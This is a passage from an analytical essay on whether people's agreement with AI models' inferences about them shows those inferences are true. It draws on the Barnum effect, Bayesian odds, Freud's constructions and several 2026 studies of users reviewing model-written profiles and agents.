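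A recent reply, *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), argues that sceptics have confused the psychological causes of a decision with the process of deciding, and that only the process is a proper target for introspection. A shopper could then know that she compared four pairs and settled on one without knowing that their position had influenced her choice. Dana could know that she saw a wrong figure and decided to fix it without knowing why she had reopened an approved report. This seems a fair defence of much of her authority about her own decisions, but it does not extend to claims about causes, which models tend to add.

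### Traits that other people judge better

Traits raise a different problem because friends and colleagues can also see how someone behaves. *Who Knows What About a Person* (Vazire, 2010) compared the self-ratings of 165 people with ratings by four friends and up to four strangers. Vazire expected people to be better judges of their own hard-to-observe traits, such as anxiety, and others to be better judges of very desirable or undesirable traits, such as intelligence.

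To find out who was right, she needed a measure that depended on neither set of ratings. *Bright Spots and Blind Spots in Self-Knowledge* (2010), her essay for the National Humanities Center, describes how she measured anxiety. Each participant gave a speech to a stern experimenter about what they liked and disliked about their own body. Coders then watched videos of the speeches for signs such as nervous hand and mouth movements. Other tasks measured self-esteem, talkativeness, assertiveness, intelligence and creativity.

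| Traits | More accurate ratings |
|---|---|
| Anxiety, self-esteem | The person's own |
| Talkativeness, assertiveness | No difference |
| Intelligence, creativity | Friends' |

Vazire found that friends and family usually rated people's intelligence and creativity more favorably than people rated themselves. But they exaggerated roughly in proportion to the real differences, so the people they rated highest did score highest. Self-ratings of these traits were much less closely related to the scores.

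These results support trusting Dana's account of her fear more than her account of her perfectionism. Fear is internal, while perfectionism involves both internal standards and how often she redoes things, which a colleague could count. "Perfectionism" is also a loaded word that some people are proud of and others resent. Vazire did not test perfectionism, so its place in the table is a guess.

Her accuracy measure also compares people with one another. It shows that those who call themselves anxious tend to look more anxious in a stressful speech, but not how often an individual is right to agree with a particular statement about themselves. The pattern may not be very strong in daily life. In *Knowing Me, Knowing You*, Vazire and Mehl had people wear a recorder for four days and found that their own ratings and those of people close to them predicted everyday behaviour about equally well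 overall. Beer and Vazire (2017) tested Vazire's model again in *Evaluating the predictive validity of personality trait judgments*, recording 87 people over two days, and found modest effects.

### Descriptions that fit almost anyone

People may also agree with a description because it would suit nearly everybody. Forer (1949), in *The Fallacy of Personal Validation*, demonstrated this on the 39 students in his introductory psychology class. They filled in his Diagnostic Interest Blank, a questionnaire about hobbies, reading, and secret hopes. A week later, each student received a typed personality sketch with their name on it. The sketches were identical, so Forer had seated the students two seats apart, on the pretext of a quiz. He had taken most of the 13 statements in the sketch from an astrology book sold at newsstands.

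The students rated how well the sketch revealed the basic characteristics of their personality, from 0 (poor) to 5 (perfect). The mean rating was 4.26, and only five students gave it less than 4. The students also marked each statement true, false or uncertain, and accepted 10.2 of the 13 on average. All but one student accepted "You have a tendency to be critical of yourself". When Forer read out the first statement and asked who had something similar, every hand went up and the class laughed.

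*The 'Barnum Effect' in Personality Assessment* (Dickson and Kelly, 1985), a review of the research that followed, notes that people accept many such statements because the statements are true of them. Most people do criticise themselves, for example, so the experiment doesn't show that people will believe anything about themselves. The students' mistake was to credit the test for the statements' accuracy. Even the most sceptical student, who accepted only five statements and gave the sketch a 2, gave the questionnaire a 4 out of 5. If an assistant told Dana that she can be hard on herself, she could make the same mistake by trusting its next claim because it seemed to know her.

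Forer concluded that people's judgments of a whole sketch are more misleading than their judgments of single statements, which is a good reason to show Dana her four claims one at a time. It also helps to ask her whether a claim fits her better than it fits other people. Dickson and Kelly describe a study in which students rated a generic sketch as accurate but, when asked directly, said it did not describe them as unique individuals.

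They also found that people accept favourable descriptions more readily than unfavourable ones, and that labelling a description "for you" tends to increase acceptance. An assistant's memory page presents its descriptions this way by default. People are less likely to accept a false statement when it is specific. Few would agree that they have one brown eye and one grey eye, and people often have no trouble telling true specific feedback from false. In other research, however, students accepted some specific descriptions that were wrong, though without much enthusiasm.

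### Predictions and fortunes from AI

Recent studies suggest that people respond to AI systems in much the same way. Lee (2024), in *The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction*, had 238 people answer questionnaires and play a simulated investment game. They then read predictions about their future investing that supposedly came from an AI system, astrology and personality psychology. Lee had made up the predictions and randomly assigned each person favourable or unfavourable ones. People rated the favourable predictions as more valid, personalized, reliable and useful. Those who believed the astrological and personality-based predictions also tended to believe the AI ones.

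Some people ask language models to tell their fortunes. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Fortunetelling with Large Language Models in China*, coded 1,045 social media posts about the practice and found that 60.77% were positive and 6.32% negative. In *Divination by Prompt* (2026), Li, Wang and colleagues analysed more than 23,000 posts and comments and found that users often called a reading accurate because it matched their life story or later events seemed to confirm it. Some users ran the same reading several times or compared models. This tests whether the answers are consistent, not whether they are accurate, because several models could produce the same vague flattery.

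These results are easy to overinterpret. Lin and colleagues counted jokes about AI replacing human fortune-tellers as positive posts, so a positive post is not necessarily a sincere endorsement. The 20 users they interviewed cared more about emotional support than accurate prediction, and the readings rarely changed what they already believed. People who post about a fortune may also be more impressed than people who don't.

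Lee describes the investment predictions as demonstrably false, but a prediction that ignores how someone played can still come true by luck. Neither Lee nor Lin and colleagues compared people's acceptance of claims known to be true with their acceptance of those known to be false. Without that comparison, nobody can calculate how strongly a person's agreement supports a claim about them.

### The value of a yes

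The missing figure is the false acceptance rate, the share of false claims that a reviewer accepts as true. If it were known, the rule for updating odds would show what a yes is worth:

odds after a yes = odds before × (share of true claims accepted / false acceptance rate)

Suppose people accept 85% of true claims about themselves and 70% of false ones. These rates are illustrative, as are the others in this section. A yes then multiplies the odds that a claim is true by 0.85 / 0.70 = 1.21, raising a 50% chance to about 55%. If people accepted only 10% of false claims, a yes would multiply the odds by 8.5 and raise a 50% chance to 89%.

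When a person rejects a claim, the calculation uses rejection rates instead of acceptance rates. In the first case, people reject 15% of true claims and 30% of false ones, so a rejection halves the odds that the claim is true.

| | 70% of false claims accepted | 10% of false claims accepted |
|---|---|---|
| A yes multiplies the odds by | 1.21 | 8.5 |
| Chance that the claim is true after a yes | 55% | 89% |
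| A no multiplies the odds by | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| Chance that the claim is true after a no | 33% | 14% |

In the 70% column, a no is more informative than a yes, because people who accept most things rarely say no. A designer whose users approve nearly everything should therefore pay particular attention to the few claims they reject.

The low rate is plausible for specific facts that Dana would remember, such as whether she rewrote an approved report or manages a restaurant. The high rate is plausible for vague or flattering traits, and for causes that sound right. "You hold yourself to high standards" is vague and flattering, and it is also a cause that sounds right if the assistant offers it as the reason for her late night. The rate for the fear is probably somewhere between the two. Dana knows her own feelings, but mild unease about a boss is common enough that many people could say yes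 to "fear" without having much of it.

How common a trait is also matters. If 95% of people are self-critical, the claim that Dana is self-critical has a 95% chance of being true before she answers, and at the weaker rates her yes raises that to about 96%. The claim is almost certainly right, but it barely distinguishes her from most people.

The same arithmetic applies to published acceptance rates. In the email trial by Shaikh and colleagues, people rated 76% of the system's propositions accurate. If people accept 85% of true claims and 10% of false ones, about 88% of the propositions must have been true. If they accept 70% of false claims instead of 10%, only 40% must have been true. The trial's results don't establish which case is closer to the truth, although many of the propositions were specific enough to make the worse case unlikely. To measure the false acceptance rate, researchers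 have to include claims they know are false, such as decoy descriptions written about somebody else.

### When neither yes nor no settles the matter

Sigmund Freud, the founder of psychoanalysis, answered a critic of analysts' methods in "Constructions in Analysis" (1937). A construction was an analyst's account of a part of the patient's early life that the patient had forgotten. The critic said that analysts played "Heads I win, tails you lose", because they took a patient's agreement as proof that a construction was right and disagreement as resistance, which they also counted as proof.

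Freud replied that he took neither a yes nor a no at face value. A patient might say yes out of real recognition, say it without meaning anything by it, or use it to keep the analyst away from something more painful. A no could be justified, but Freud thought it more often came from resistance. The only safe conclusion, in his view, was that the construction was incomplete. He looked instead for indirect confirmation, especially new memories that extended the construction, but also slips of the tongue. When he suggested to one patient that a fee seemed too high to him, the man meant to answer that ten dollars meant nothing to him, but said "ten shillings".

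The critic's complaint has a mathematical form. Before Dana answers, the chance that a claim is true has to equal the average of its chances after a yes and after a no, weighted by how likely each answer is. In the 70% case above, she would say yes 77.5% of the time:

0.775 × 54.8% + 0.225 × 33.3% = 50%

If a person's agreement makes a claim about them more likely to be true, their disagreement must make it less likely. An analyst who counts both answers as support has made a mathematical error, whatever theory they use.

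Freud's stated position avoids that error because he gives both answers little weight. But if an analyst can attribute every no to resistance or incompleteness, no answer can count against a construction, so a yes can't count in its favour either. The philosopher Karl Popper made a broader version of this objection in *Conjectures and Refutations* (1963), arguing that psychoanalysts could explain any behaviour, so nothing could show them to be wrong.

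Freud had a point about denial, since people sometimes reject claims that are true but embarrassing. Suppose there is a 50% chance that Dana has the fear, and that she would admit to it only half the time if she had it and claim it 10% of the time if she didn't. Her no would then lower the chance to 36%, and her yes would raise it to 83%. So a reviewer can reasonably discount a no, as long as the discount is limited and there is a reason for it. A model that responds to Dana's rejection of "perfectionist" by noting that she is "defensive about her perfectionism" discounts her no without a limit or a reason.

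Adolf Grünbaum, a philosopher of science, criticized the indirect confirmations in *The Foundations of Psychoanalysis* (1984). Unlike Popper, he thought that much of psychoanalysis was testable, but he argued that suggestion had contaminated the evidence from analysts' sessions.

1. The analyst conveys an interpretation, perhaps without meaning to, through questions and through which remarks get a follow-up.
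2. The patient trusts the analyst and wants to cooperate, and so comes up with memories and associations that fit.
3. Such memories would therefore appear whether or not the interpretation was true.
4. Evidence that would appear either way does not support the interpretation.

In 1937, Freud claimed that people exaggerated the danger of suggestion and that he had never misused it in his own practice. He had made a better argument in his 1917 lectures, where he said that an interpretation could cure a patient only if it tallied with something real in the patient. Grünbaum replied that patients also recover with rival treatments or none, so a recovery doesn't show that the interpretation was correct.

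Step 3 is stronger than it needs to be. Suggestion may make fitting memories more common without making them equally common for true and false interpretations, so these memories could still be weak evidence. But experiments support the general worry that a description can produce the self-report that later seems to confirm it. In one experiment described by Dickson and Kelly, people read an astrological profile that called them either high or low in dominance and in their liking for change, then filled in a personality questionnaire. Those given the "high" profile rated themselves significantly higher. Similarly, misleading questions added false details to people's memories of a filmed robbery.

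Freud's standard and Grünbaum's objection together suggest looking at what Dana adds after she says yes. If she adds that she has always worried what people think, she may only be extending the model's idea. If she mentions the appraisal last spring, she supplies a specific event that the model had no way to suggest and that someone could look up in her personnel file. A harsh appraisal wouldn't prove that she is afraid, since not everyone is bothered by one, but it would make the fear considerably more likely.

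## Studies in which people review models' accounts of them

In three studies published between January and July 2026, people judged what a model had inferred about them. They reviewed single inferences from their ChatGPT histories in one study, an agent that answered questions on their behalf in another, and a profile of their values in the third. In all three, people mostly recognised themselves. How much that recognition proves depends on which claims they saw and whether they had answered for themselves before reading the model's version.

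### Twelve inferences per person

Monteiro and colleagues built the Reflective Layer, a tool that shows people what a model can infer from their conversations with ChatGPT. It adapts the general user models of Shaikh and colleagues to chat histories and sorts its inferences into six categories: identity, psychometric traits, interests, behaviour, relationships and goals. For example, the tool may observe that someone is a software engineer at Google and infer that they earn $180,000 to $250,000 a year.

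The participants were 18 regular ChatGPT users in the United States. The tool generated 7,395 inferences from 3,746 of their messages, about two per message. Each participant explored their own inferences for 15 to 20 minutes, then rated twelve. They chose the one that stood out to them in each of six categories. The tool then chose the remaining inference in each category with the highest sensitivity score. This score is a model's estimate of how private, unexpected or harmful an inference would be if disclosed. One participant had only one inference about relationships, so participants rated 215 inferences in total instead of 216.

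Participants rated six statements about each inference from 1 to 5 and could read the source messages for context. One statement was "This inference is accurate about me/my life." The other five were about whether the inference was meaningful, useful for the system to know, intrusive, comfortable and surprising.

| Rating for accuracy | Inferences | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate (4 or 5) | 166 | 77.2% |
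| Neutral (3) | 15 | 7.0% |
| Inaccurate (1 or 2) | 34 | 15.8% |

People reacted with more curiosity than distress, although 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one inference. They found 22 inferences inaccurate and uncomfortable, and 15 accurate but uncomfortable. If "inaccurate" here means a rating of 1 or 2, people were uncomfortable with 65% of the 34 inaccurate inferences and 9% of the 166 accurate ones. Discomfort was therefore a fair sign of error, but people who questioned only the inferences that bothered them would have missed 12 of the 34 they considered wrong.

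The accurate but uncomfortable inferences included one about gender identity, drawn from a conversation about legal records, and others that exposed a researcher's unpublished work. Participants also rated 23 accurate inferences as not worth the system having. One participant, who used ChatGPT mainly for work, saw no need for it to remember anything about family. Deleting everything that made participants uncomfortable would have removed at least 15 claims they believed.

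### Why 77.2% is not an accuracy rate

Participants rated only 2.9% of the inferences, and neither rule for selecting them was random. An inference can stand out because it is strikingly right or absurdly wrong, and it can get a high sensitivity score whether it is a bold guess or a plain fact about someone's illness. The selection rules could therefore have raised or lowered the figure, and it is impossible to tell which from the study's design.

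Sampling the same number of inferences from each category also distorts the estimate of overall accuracy. Suppose the tool makes 300 inferences about someone's interests, 90% of them accurate, and 20 about their relationships, 40% of them accurate. Overall, 87% of the 320 inferences are accurate, but a sample with equal numbers from both categories would give 65%.

The ratings also measure agreement, and people can agree with false claims. Monteiro and colleagues did not collect anyone's chat history, and saw an inference only if the participant chose to share it. This was a sensible protection, but it meant nobody else could check whether the messages supported the inferences. The 77.2% is close to the 76% and 79% in the trials by Shaikh and colleagues, but all three are acceptance rates, so the similarity doesn't show how many of the claims were true.

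Allowing a system to use an inference is even weaker evidence that the inference is accurate. Monteiro and colleagues examined what predicted people's comfort with ChatGPT's provider, advertisers or other tools using an inference. Perceived accuracy made no significant difference once they controlled for how useful, intrusive, surprising and meaningful people found the inference. If Dana lets an assistant keep using the label "perfectionist", she may do so only because she finds the results convenient.

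### Tracing an inference to its messages

The Reflective Layer links each inference to the observations behind it, and each observation to a message. One participant found that the tool had treated a single request as a habit, and she wanted to be able to reply, "I only asked you one time." Anyone could have spotted this error by counting the messages behind the inference, but participants found other errors because they knew why a message was in their history.

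| Source of the inference | What the tool inferred | What the participant knew |
|---|---|---|
| A job description | A detail in it was true of the participant | It described a job they were applying for |
| Brainstorming about acting | The participant was interested in acting | The ideas were for a business class |
| Messages from a shared account | They were about the participant | Another person had written them |

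In these cases, the model could have interpreted every word correctly and still been wrong about the person. An outside reviewer with the same chats might well have accepted the inference that the person was interested in acting. People reviewing inferences about themselves have an advantage here because they know which messages were about them and which were material for a task.

Monteiro and colleagues report that participants used the links to distinguish claims taken out of context from claims with no basis. But every participant had the links, so the study can't show how many errors people would have missed without them.

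The links are less decisive when the messages are genuine and relevant. The link from "perfectionist" takes Dana to a message she wrote about her own report. She can object that one message is too little evidence, but ten similar messages would still fit several explanations. When the tool inferred that one participant might be socially isolated, she responded, "Oh, my God, it knows." Her reaction is some evidence, because she is in a good position to know whether she feels isolated, but the study had no other measure to compare it with.

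Monteiro and colleagues recommend that systems require more evidence before making broad claims, and let inferences about temporary situations expire. Requiring more evidence would have prevented the error about the habit. Expiry would suit a claim that someone is looking for a job, which may stop being true within a few months.

### Agents that answer for a person

A description can seem right and still poorly predict how someone would answer a new question. *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* (Fell, 2026) describes a five-step study in which 12 people in the UK helped build agents to represent their preferences about home energy.

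1. Participants completed a survey about their values, personality, home, finances and attitudes.
2. GPT-5, running in Microsoft 365 Copilot, used the answers to write a description of each person.
3. In an online interview of about an hour, the person corrected the description and added to it.
4. The person answered up to three questions about energy and then read the agent's answers. If an answer was too far off, the model revised the description and, where time allowed, the agent tried again.
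5. In a later survey, the person answered questions about new situations, and the agent answered the same questions separately.

One interview question concerned a tariff that would cut a household's annual bill by a third. In return, the supplier would limit the household's power between 4 p.m. and 7 p.m. on winter weekdays, leaving too little to run a cooker, a kettle or electric heating. Participants said whether the tariff should be legal and whether they would want it.

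People added to their descriptions more often than they corrected them. They mentioned caring for relatives, daily routines, and a health condition that could make it harmful to turn down the heating. One said she would "rather be cold and have beautiful windows". A survey about values could easily miss details like these, which matter a great deal to an agent that may control the heating.

Many of the corrections toned down flattering claims. One participant, whom the model had described as environmentally responsible, said that "whether I really am is another matter". Another was not sure she was calm and emotionally stable, and a third said she was only moderately open to new experience. The prompt had encouraged such claims by telling the model to connect survey answers to likely behaviour, but it also prohibited inferences that the answers did not directly support.

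Some participants were unsure whether to enjoy a compliment or correct it. Their objections show that people can notice an overstated trait, but nobody knows how many other compliments they left uncorrected.

### Strong approval, uneven matches

In the final survey, ten people strongly agreed that their agent did a good job of representing their preferences, one somewhat agreed, and one strongly disagreed. These ratings were more favorable than the interviews. Fell classed four people's closing interview remarks as mid-range or critical, so at least two of those four must later have strongly agreed.

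Participants gave these ratings without seeing how their agents had answered the new questions. They judged from the interview, where most of the answers they saw had fitted from the start or improved after a revision.

On the new questions, some agents took the same side as their person every time, while at least one disagreed almost throughout. The agents also differed from the participants as a group:

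- People sometimes chose neither to support nor to oppose a proposal, but no agent did.
- The agents answered "strongly" more often.
- Asked what discount they would want on electricity from a local school, people gave widely varying figures, while the agents' figures clustered around the middle of the scale.
- On a proposal to slow electric car charging when wind and solar power were low, whenever a person and their agent took opposite sides, the agent was in favour and the person against.

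The interviews had not covered car charging. People who opposed the proposal worried that they might need the car urgently, while the agents wrote about managing the electricity grid and often cited the person's "core values".

Agents matched people best on questions where people agreed with each other. This would happen even if the descriptions were useless. If all 12 agents ignored their descriptions and opposed a proposal, they would match 11 of the 12 people when 11 opposed it, but only six when six did. Fell makes the same point, writing that alignment was better "when the agent description mattered less". He did not give agents other participants' descriptions as a test, which would have shown how much the personal details contributed.

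A correction can also fix one answer without making the description a better guide to the person's views. Two agents supported a social tariff (cheaper energy for households on certain benefits), although the people they represented did not. Neither agent would rule it out until its description said that the person preferred other kinds of help. In the later survey, one of these agents opposed a proposal for such a tariff and cited that preference, but this time the participant was neutral. The correction may have been too broad, or the participant may have changed their mind.

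### The overtrust engine

Fell argues that helping to build an agent can make people trust it more than its performance justifies. He calls this an "overtrust engine" and suggests it has several causes.

- **Limited tests.** A poor answer led to a revision, so most people finished the interview having seen the agent do well.
- **The Barnum effect.** People may accept general statements about themselves even more readily after watching the system add their details.
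- **Positive bias.** Participants were excited by good answers and may have wanted something they had helped to make to succeed.
- **Social desirability.** An agent may express a more considerate view than the person did, and the person may like to be seen as holding it.

One participant wanted a social tariff to vary by time of day, partly because it might discourage people from watching television all day. The agent instead stressed how hard it could be for struggling households to shift their power use to other times. The participant then said that the agent had "very, very cleverly captured everything that I would want".

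Another participant opposed automated control of appliances. After reading the agent's answer, he decided that he only objected to control by a third party and would happily use smart controls himself. The agent may have helped him clarify his own view, because it drew a distinction he had not made. The participant in the television example, by contrast, accepted an argument that conflicted with their own. In both cases the person's view moved closer to the agent's, and a rating collected afterwards would count that agreement as a sign that the agent had understood them.

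Fell suggests the Barnum effect as an explanation but did not test it. He could have done so by varying how general the statements were, or by showing people agents based on someone else. The study also had no group who received a finished agent without helping to build it, so it can't show that participation increased trust. Fell writes in his subtitle that participation "may drive overtrust", and the evidence doesn't support a stronger claim.

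Fell also warns against treating the later survey as a stable "ground truth". Few people have settled views on car-charging rules, and they may answer the same question differently a week later. He did not ask anyone the same question twice, so it is unknown how much of the mismatch came from people changing their answers. But such changes would not explain why the agents resembled one another or never chose "neither". Participants couldn't notice these patterns because each saw only one agent.

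### A persona with the opposite values

Yun, Su and Wang (2026), in *AI and My Values*, gave people deliberately wrong accounts of themselves as well as ones meant to be right. Their 20 participants, aged 23 on average, chatted for about a month with Day, a chatbot running on Claude Sonnet 4. Day was instructed to act like a close friend and never identify itself as an AI, but its instructions did not mention values. Participants sent it 159 messages on average. They also completed a standard questionnaire with 57 items about 19 values, such as achievement, tradition and caring for nature.

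In a long interview, participants first explored a map of the topics they had discussed with Day. They then read how a model had answered five questions in their place. Two questions were the same for everyone. One was about wealth and the duties of the wealthy, and the other was about whether community bonds or individual freedom matters more. Participants had written the remaining three themselves, as questions they would ask a possible friend.

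For each question, participants saw answers from four unlabelled personas and rated them from 1 ("not like me at all") to 6 ("very much like me"). The table gives the average ratings.

| Basis of the persona | Wealth | Community | Their own questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chats with Day | 4.80 | 4.95 | 4.83 |
| Questionnaire scores | 4.85 | 4.50 | 4.62 |
| Random values | 3.55 | 3.35 | 3.70 |
| Opposite of the person | 2.85 | 3.10 | 2.27 |

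On average, people clearly distinguished the chat persona from its opposite, with a gap of 2.56 points on their own questions, 1.95 on wealth and 1.85 on community. Forer's experiment couldn't show this, because his students saw only one sketch. Yun and colleagues report that people generally found the opposite persona easy to identify, and that some said aloud during the blind test that it was off.

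Comparison with an opposite persona is an easy test, though. In a published example, the opposite persona used the phrase "I would posit that individual liberty" in its answer to the question about community, while the other three wrote casually. A participant could have rejected it for its tone alone. Yun and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings reflected both what an answer said and how it sounded.

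The random persona is a better baseline because it used no information about the person. It still averaged 3.70 on people's own questions, and some participants said they gave it middling scores because it was agreeable and general. The chat persona scored 1.13 points higher, less than half its lead over the opposite persona. It scored only 0.21 higher than the questionnaire persona, which did not use the chats. The chats supplied details, such as one participant's fear of heights, that made an answer feel personal, but they added little to the average rating.

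Some people gave high ratings to both the chat persona and its opposite. One gave both a 6 and explained that the two were "not contradictory". Dana might likewise agree that she holds herself to high standards and that she knows when to let things go. Her agreement with one claim does not mean she would reject a claim intended as its opposite.

### When the model's reasons changed people's minds

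A model also completed the values questionnaire for each participant, using only their chats, and gave a reason for every answer. Its answers matched the participant's exactly 30.1% of the time and came within one point 63.6% of the time. For comparison, two answers chosen at random on the six-point scale would match exactly 16.7% of the time and come within one point 44.4% of the time.

Chance agreement is higher still when most people give similar answers. On the value of forming one's own ideas, 74.6% of the model's answers were within one point, but weighted kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa that gives partial credit for near misses, was 0.01. The model could barely tell who valued this more and who valued it less. On humility, only 58.7% of its answers were within one point, but kappa was 0.48, the highest for any value.

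Participants then compared two unlabelled charts of their values. Fifteen preferred the chart from their own questionnaire and five preferred the model's. Some of the five had reasons to distrust their own answers. One had misread several items, and another said that Koreans tend to choose the middle of a scale.

After learning which chart was which, participants could read the model's reasons. Their reactions varied.

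| Value | Own rating | Model's rating | Response to the model's account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Living in a secure and stable country | 5 | 2 | Began to accept the model's view |
| Caring for nature | 5 | 2 | Said that she cares but does little about it |
| Being wealthy | 5 | 2 | Called the reasoning "super forced" |
| Never being shamed | 3 | 6 | Said that she doesn't care much what others think |

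The model based its inference about wealth on a cheap kebab the participant had eaten for lunch, which was easy to dismiss as plainly irrelevant. It had no evidence about national security, which he had never discussed, but it inferred from his silence that he did not care about the subject. He responded, "Wait, this one is really true. I just don't think about it."

Yun and colleagues call this automation bias, the tendency to defer to an automated system. The participant may also have realised something true about himself, since people can tick "important" for things they rarely consider. The change is visible only because he had already given his own answer. If a system had shown him the claim without asking him first, his agreement would have looked like confirmation.

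Other changes had less to do with persuasion. Two participants realized they had misunderstood the questionnaire after reading the model's reasons or asking what an item meant. One said she would have answered as the model did. In her case, the model's account helped correct a mistake in the answers researchers were using to judge the model.

Reading the model's account therefore changed some people's views of their own values, but Yun and colleagues do not report how many. Participants completed the values questionnaire only once, so the study can't show whether the changes lasted.

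The researchers measured attitudes to AI before and after the study. The belief that chatbots help people understand their own thoughts and feelings changed most, rising by about half a standard deviation. By the end, 13 of the 20 participants agreed that AI can understand human values. Yun and colleagues treat such answers as evidence of how people perceive the system, not of how well it represents them.

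### What people caught and what they missed

The three studies used different materials, so their approval figures are not comparable. The table shows which materials participants had and which errors they found.

| | Monteiro and colleagues | Fell | Yun and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 18 | 12 | 20 |
| Gave their own answer first | No | Yes, to the test questions | Yes, on the questionnaire |
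| Saw a deliberately wrong account | No | No | Yes |
| Errors they caught | One-off requests treated as habits, task material treated as personal | Flattering traits, missing circumstances | Opposite personas, far-fetched evidence |
| Errors they could easily miss | False claims that felt comfortable | Poor answers to new questions, sameness across agents | Conclusions drawn from silence |

People were good at catching errors when they had specific information that the model lacked, such as who had typed a message or why the heating had to stay on. They also objected to claims that were roughly right but too strong. They were less reliable when the model gave a plausible reason for a view they had not thought much about. None of the studies tested whether people could tell that a model had attributed their behaviour to the wrong motive, as in Dana's case.

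All the samples were small, and none was random. Monteiro and colleagues recruited through their institution, social media and participants' contacts, and their 215 ratings came from only 18 people, so a few unusual participants could shift the totals. Yun and colleagues recruited through personal and professional networks. Fell chose participants from an online panel to get a varied group, and ran no statistical tests.

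Even if the samples had been random, they would be too small for precise estimates. Ten out of 12 would be compatible with about 52% to 98% of a larger population, and five out of 20 with about 9% to 49%. One participant is enough to show that someone can give up their own answer after reading a model's reason, but estimating how often people do would take a much larger study.

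## Annotators and experts who judge from the text

People who review claims about themselves catch some errors because they know things their messages don't contain, such as who typed them. Outside reviewers, such as annotators and researchers, have less reason to accept a flattering claim like "Dana is a perfectionist", because it isn't about them. But they seldom know more than the messages contain, since they usually work from the same text as the model and may never have met the person or be able to ask them anything.

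### The same-evidence argument

Suppose an annotator receives Dana's two sentences and the claim that she fears her manager's judgement. There is a short argument that the annotator can't find out whether the claim is true.

1. The model inferred the claim from the source text.
2. The annotator has the same source text and no other evidence about Dana.
3. Someone without the fear could have written the same text.
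4. The annotator would have to give the same verdict on that person as on Dana.
5. The verdict can therefore show how well the text supports the claim, but not whether the claim is true of Dana.

In terms of probability, where P(A | B) is the probability of A given B:

P(claim is true | text and verdict) = P(claim is true | text)

The annotator's verdict can help correct a poor reading of the text, such as a model's over-inference, but it adds nothing for someone who has already weighed the text correctly.

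An expert can reply that reading a text well also takes outside knowledge. A psychologist who has worked with many anxious employees may know what messages like Dana's usually mean, even without knowing anything else about her. Suppose 100 people write Dana's two sentences and 30 of them fear their manager. A model that attributes the fear to everyone is wrong 70 times. An expert who knows the true proportion would reject the claim every time and be wrong only 30 times, but Dana is one of those 30. Nobody could do better from the two sentences alone, because nothing in them distinguishes her from the 70 people who don't fear their manager.

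The expert would do much better with a more revealing text. Of 100 people who write that they feel sick before every meeting with their manager and have started avoiding the office, perhaps 95 have the fear, so an expert who accepts the claim will usually be right. Background knowledge therefore makes some inferences reliable, but the text limits how reliable they can be.

An expert can know that 30 in 100 of the writers were afraid only if someone found out which ones were by some means other than reading their messages. An expert who has read thousands of messages but never learned which writers were afraid may know the proportion no better than the model does.

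### Annotators with and without video

Kowalyshyn and Scheutz (2025), in *LLMs and their Limited Theory of Mind*, compared what annotators inferred about people's minds from dialogue alone with what annotators inferred when they also had video. The six recorded conversations contained 1,142 utterances. In each conversation, a "searcher" walked through a building looking for boxes while a "director", who had a map with mistakes in it, gave directions over an audio link. After every utterance, annotators recorded what each partner believed, wanted and had committed to, and what each thought the other believed.

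Two students first annotated the dialogues without video, working separately and then settling all their disagreements. Two annotators did the same with video from the searcher's head camera and a view of the director's map, and their version served as the reference. Three language models annotated the transcripts. A judge model then listed every mismatch with the reference. The table shows the total mismatches over the six dialogues.

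| Annotator without video | Contradicts the reference | Omits something | Adds something unsupported | Otherwise false | Score by dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 958 | 383 | 233 | 3 | 0.59 to 0.98 |
| o3-mini | 181 | 394 | 645 | 18 | 0.77 to 1.00 |
| Gemma | 813 | 1 | 446 | 5 | 0.81 to 0.94 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 931 | 930 | 1,510 | 25 | 0.00 to 0.23 |

Kowalyshyn and Scheutz calculated the scores by dividing the number of mismatches by the number of utterances, then rescaling the results so that the best in the study was 1 and the worst was 0. A score of 1 is far from perfect, since o3-mini received it with 120 mismatches in 147 utterances.

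The ranking is not reliable, because the judges made many mistakes. Each model judged its own annotations, and Claude also judged the students'. When the researchers checked the first dialogue by hand, only 98 of the 187 mismatches (52%) that Claude had found in the students' annotations were real. Of the mismatches o3-mini found in its own annotations, 88% were real. Still, the students' annotations had 98 real mismatches in 173 utterances, more than one for every two. The students had already agreed on everything by then, so their agreement did not show that they were right.

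The annotators mostly lacked a view of the building. If the searcher walked into room 3 and neither partner mentioned it, an annotator with only the dialogue might still place the searcher in room 2. Kowalyshyn and Scheutz distinguish such errors from misreadings of the dialogue but don't count the two separately, so the share of errors that video alone would have prevented is unknown.

The students added far fewer unsupported beliefs than any model. When a searcher said only "yes", for example, Gemma also recorded a belief about whether the searcher knew where a platform and a cubicle were. The exact counts are doubtful because the judge was weak, but the pattern fits the same-evidence argument. People can keep to the text better than models do and still be wrong about what it leaves out.

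Beliefs about location are also unusually easy to check, because someone standing in room 3 normally knows what is in front of them. A video of Dana's evening would be good evidence about the rewriting, since it would show her changing a figure, but it probably wouldn't reveal that she dreads her manager's judgement.

### Semantic and latent codes

Qualitative researchers interpret other people's words as part of their work. In thematic analysis, one of their most common methods, a researcher attaches short labels called codes to passages of an interview and groups the codes into themes. A semantic code stays close to what the participant expressed, while a latent code names an underlying assumption, feeling or idea. For Dana's message, "rewriting after approval" is a semantic code, and "approval brings no relief" is a latent one.

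The latent code is a higher-level inference if researchers mean it as a statement about Dana, but they don't always mean it that way. In reflexive thematic analysis, which Virginia Braun and Victoria Clarke developed, the researcher's own perspective is part of the method, so two researchers can reasonably code a passage differently. A latent code may be a useful way to read an interview without being an established fact about the person interviewed.

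Some researchers now have a model write the first set of codes, which they then review. Ornelas, Araújo and colleagues (2025) describe this review step by step in *LLM-Assisted Thematic Analysis*. The model produces a table with a quotation, its codes and a justification for them. Researchers check that each code fits its quotation, merge duplicates, reword vague labels and discard codes that oversimplify what the participant said.

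In their example, an interviewee said of a manager, "She had false empathy, it wasn't genuine." GPT-4's codes included "Recognition of false empathy". The code fits the quotation, but "recognition" implies that the interviewee was right about the manager, which nobody could learn from the quotation. A careful reviewer could change the code to "perceived false empathy", which the text supports.

### What experts thought of model-written codes

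Martinez Montes, Feldt and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models in Thematic Analysis*, asked four experts to compare experienced researchers' and language models' codes for passages from 15 interviews about software engineers' well-being. For each of 24 passages, the experts saw both sets of codes without knowing which was which, and chose the set that better captured the meaning and addressed the research question. They chose the models' codes 58 times out of 95, or 61%.

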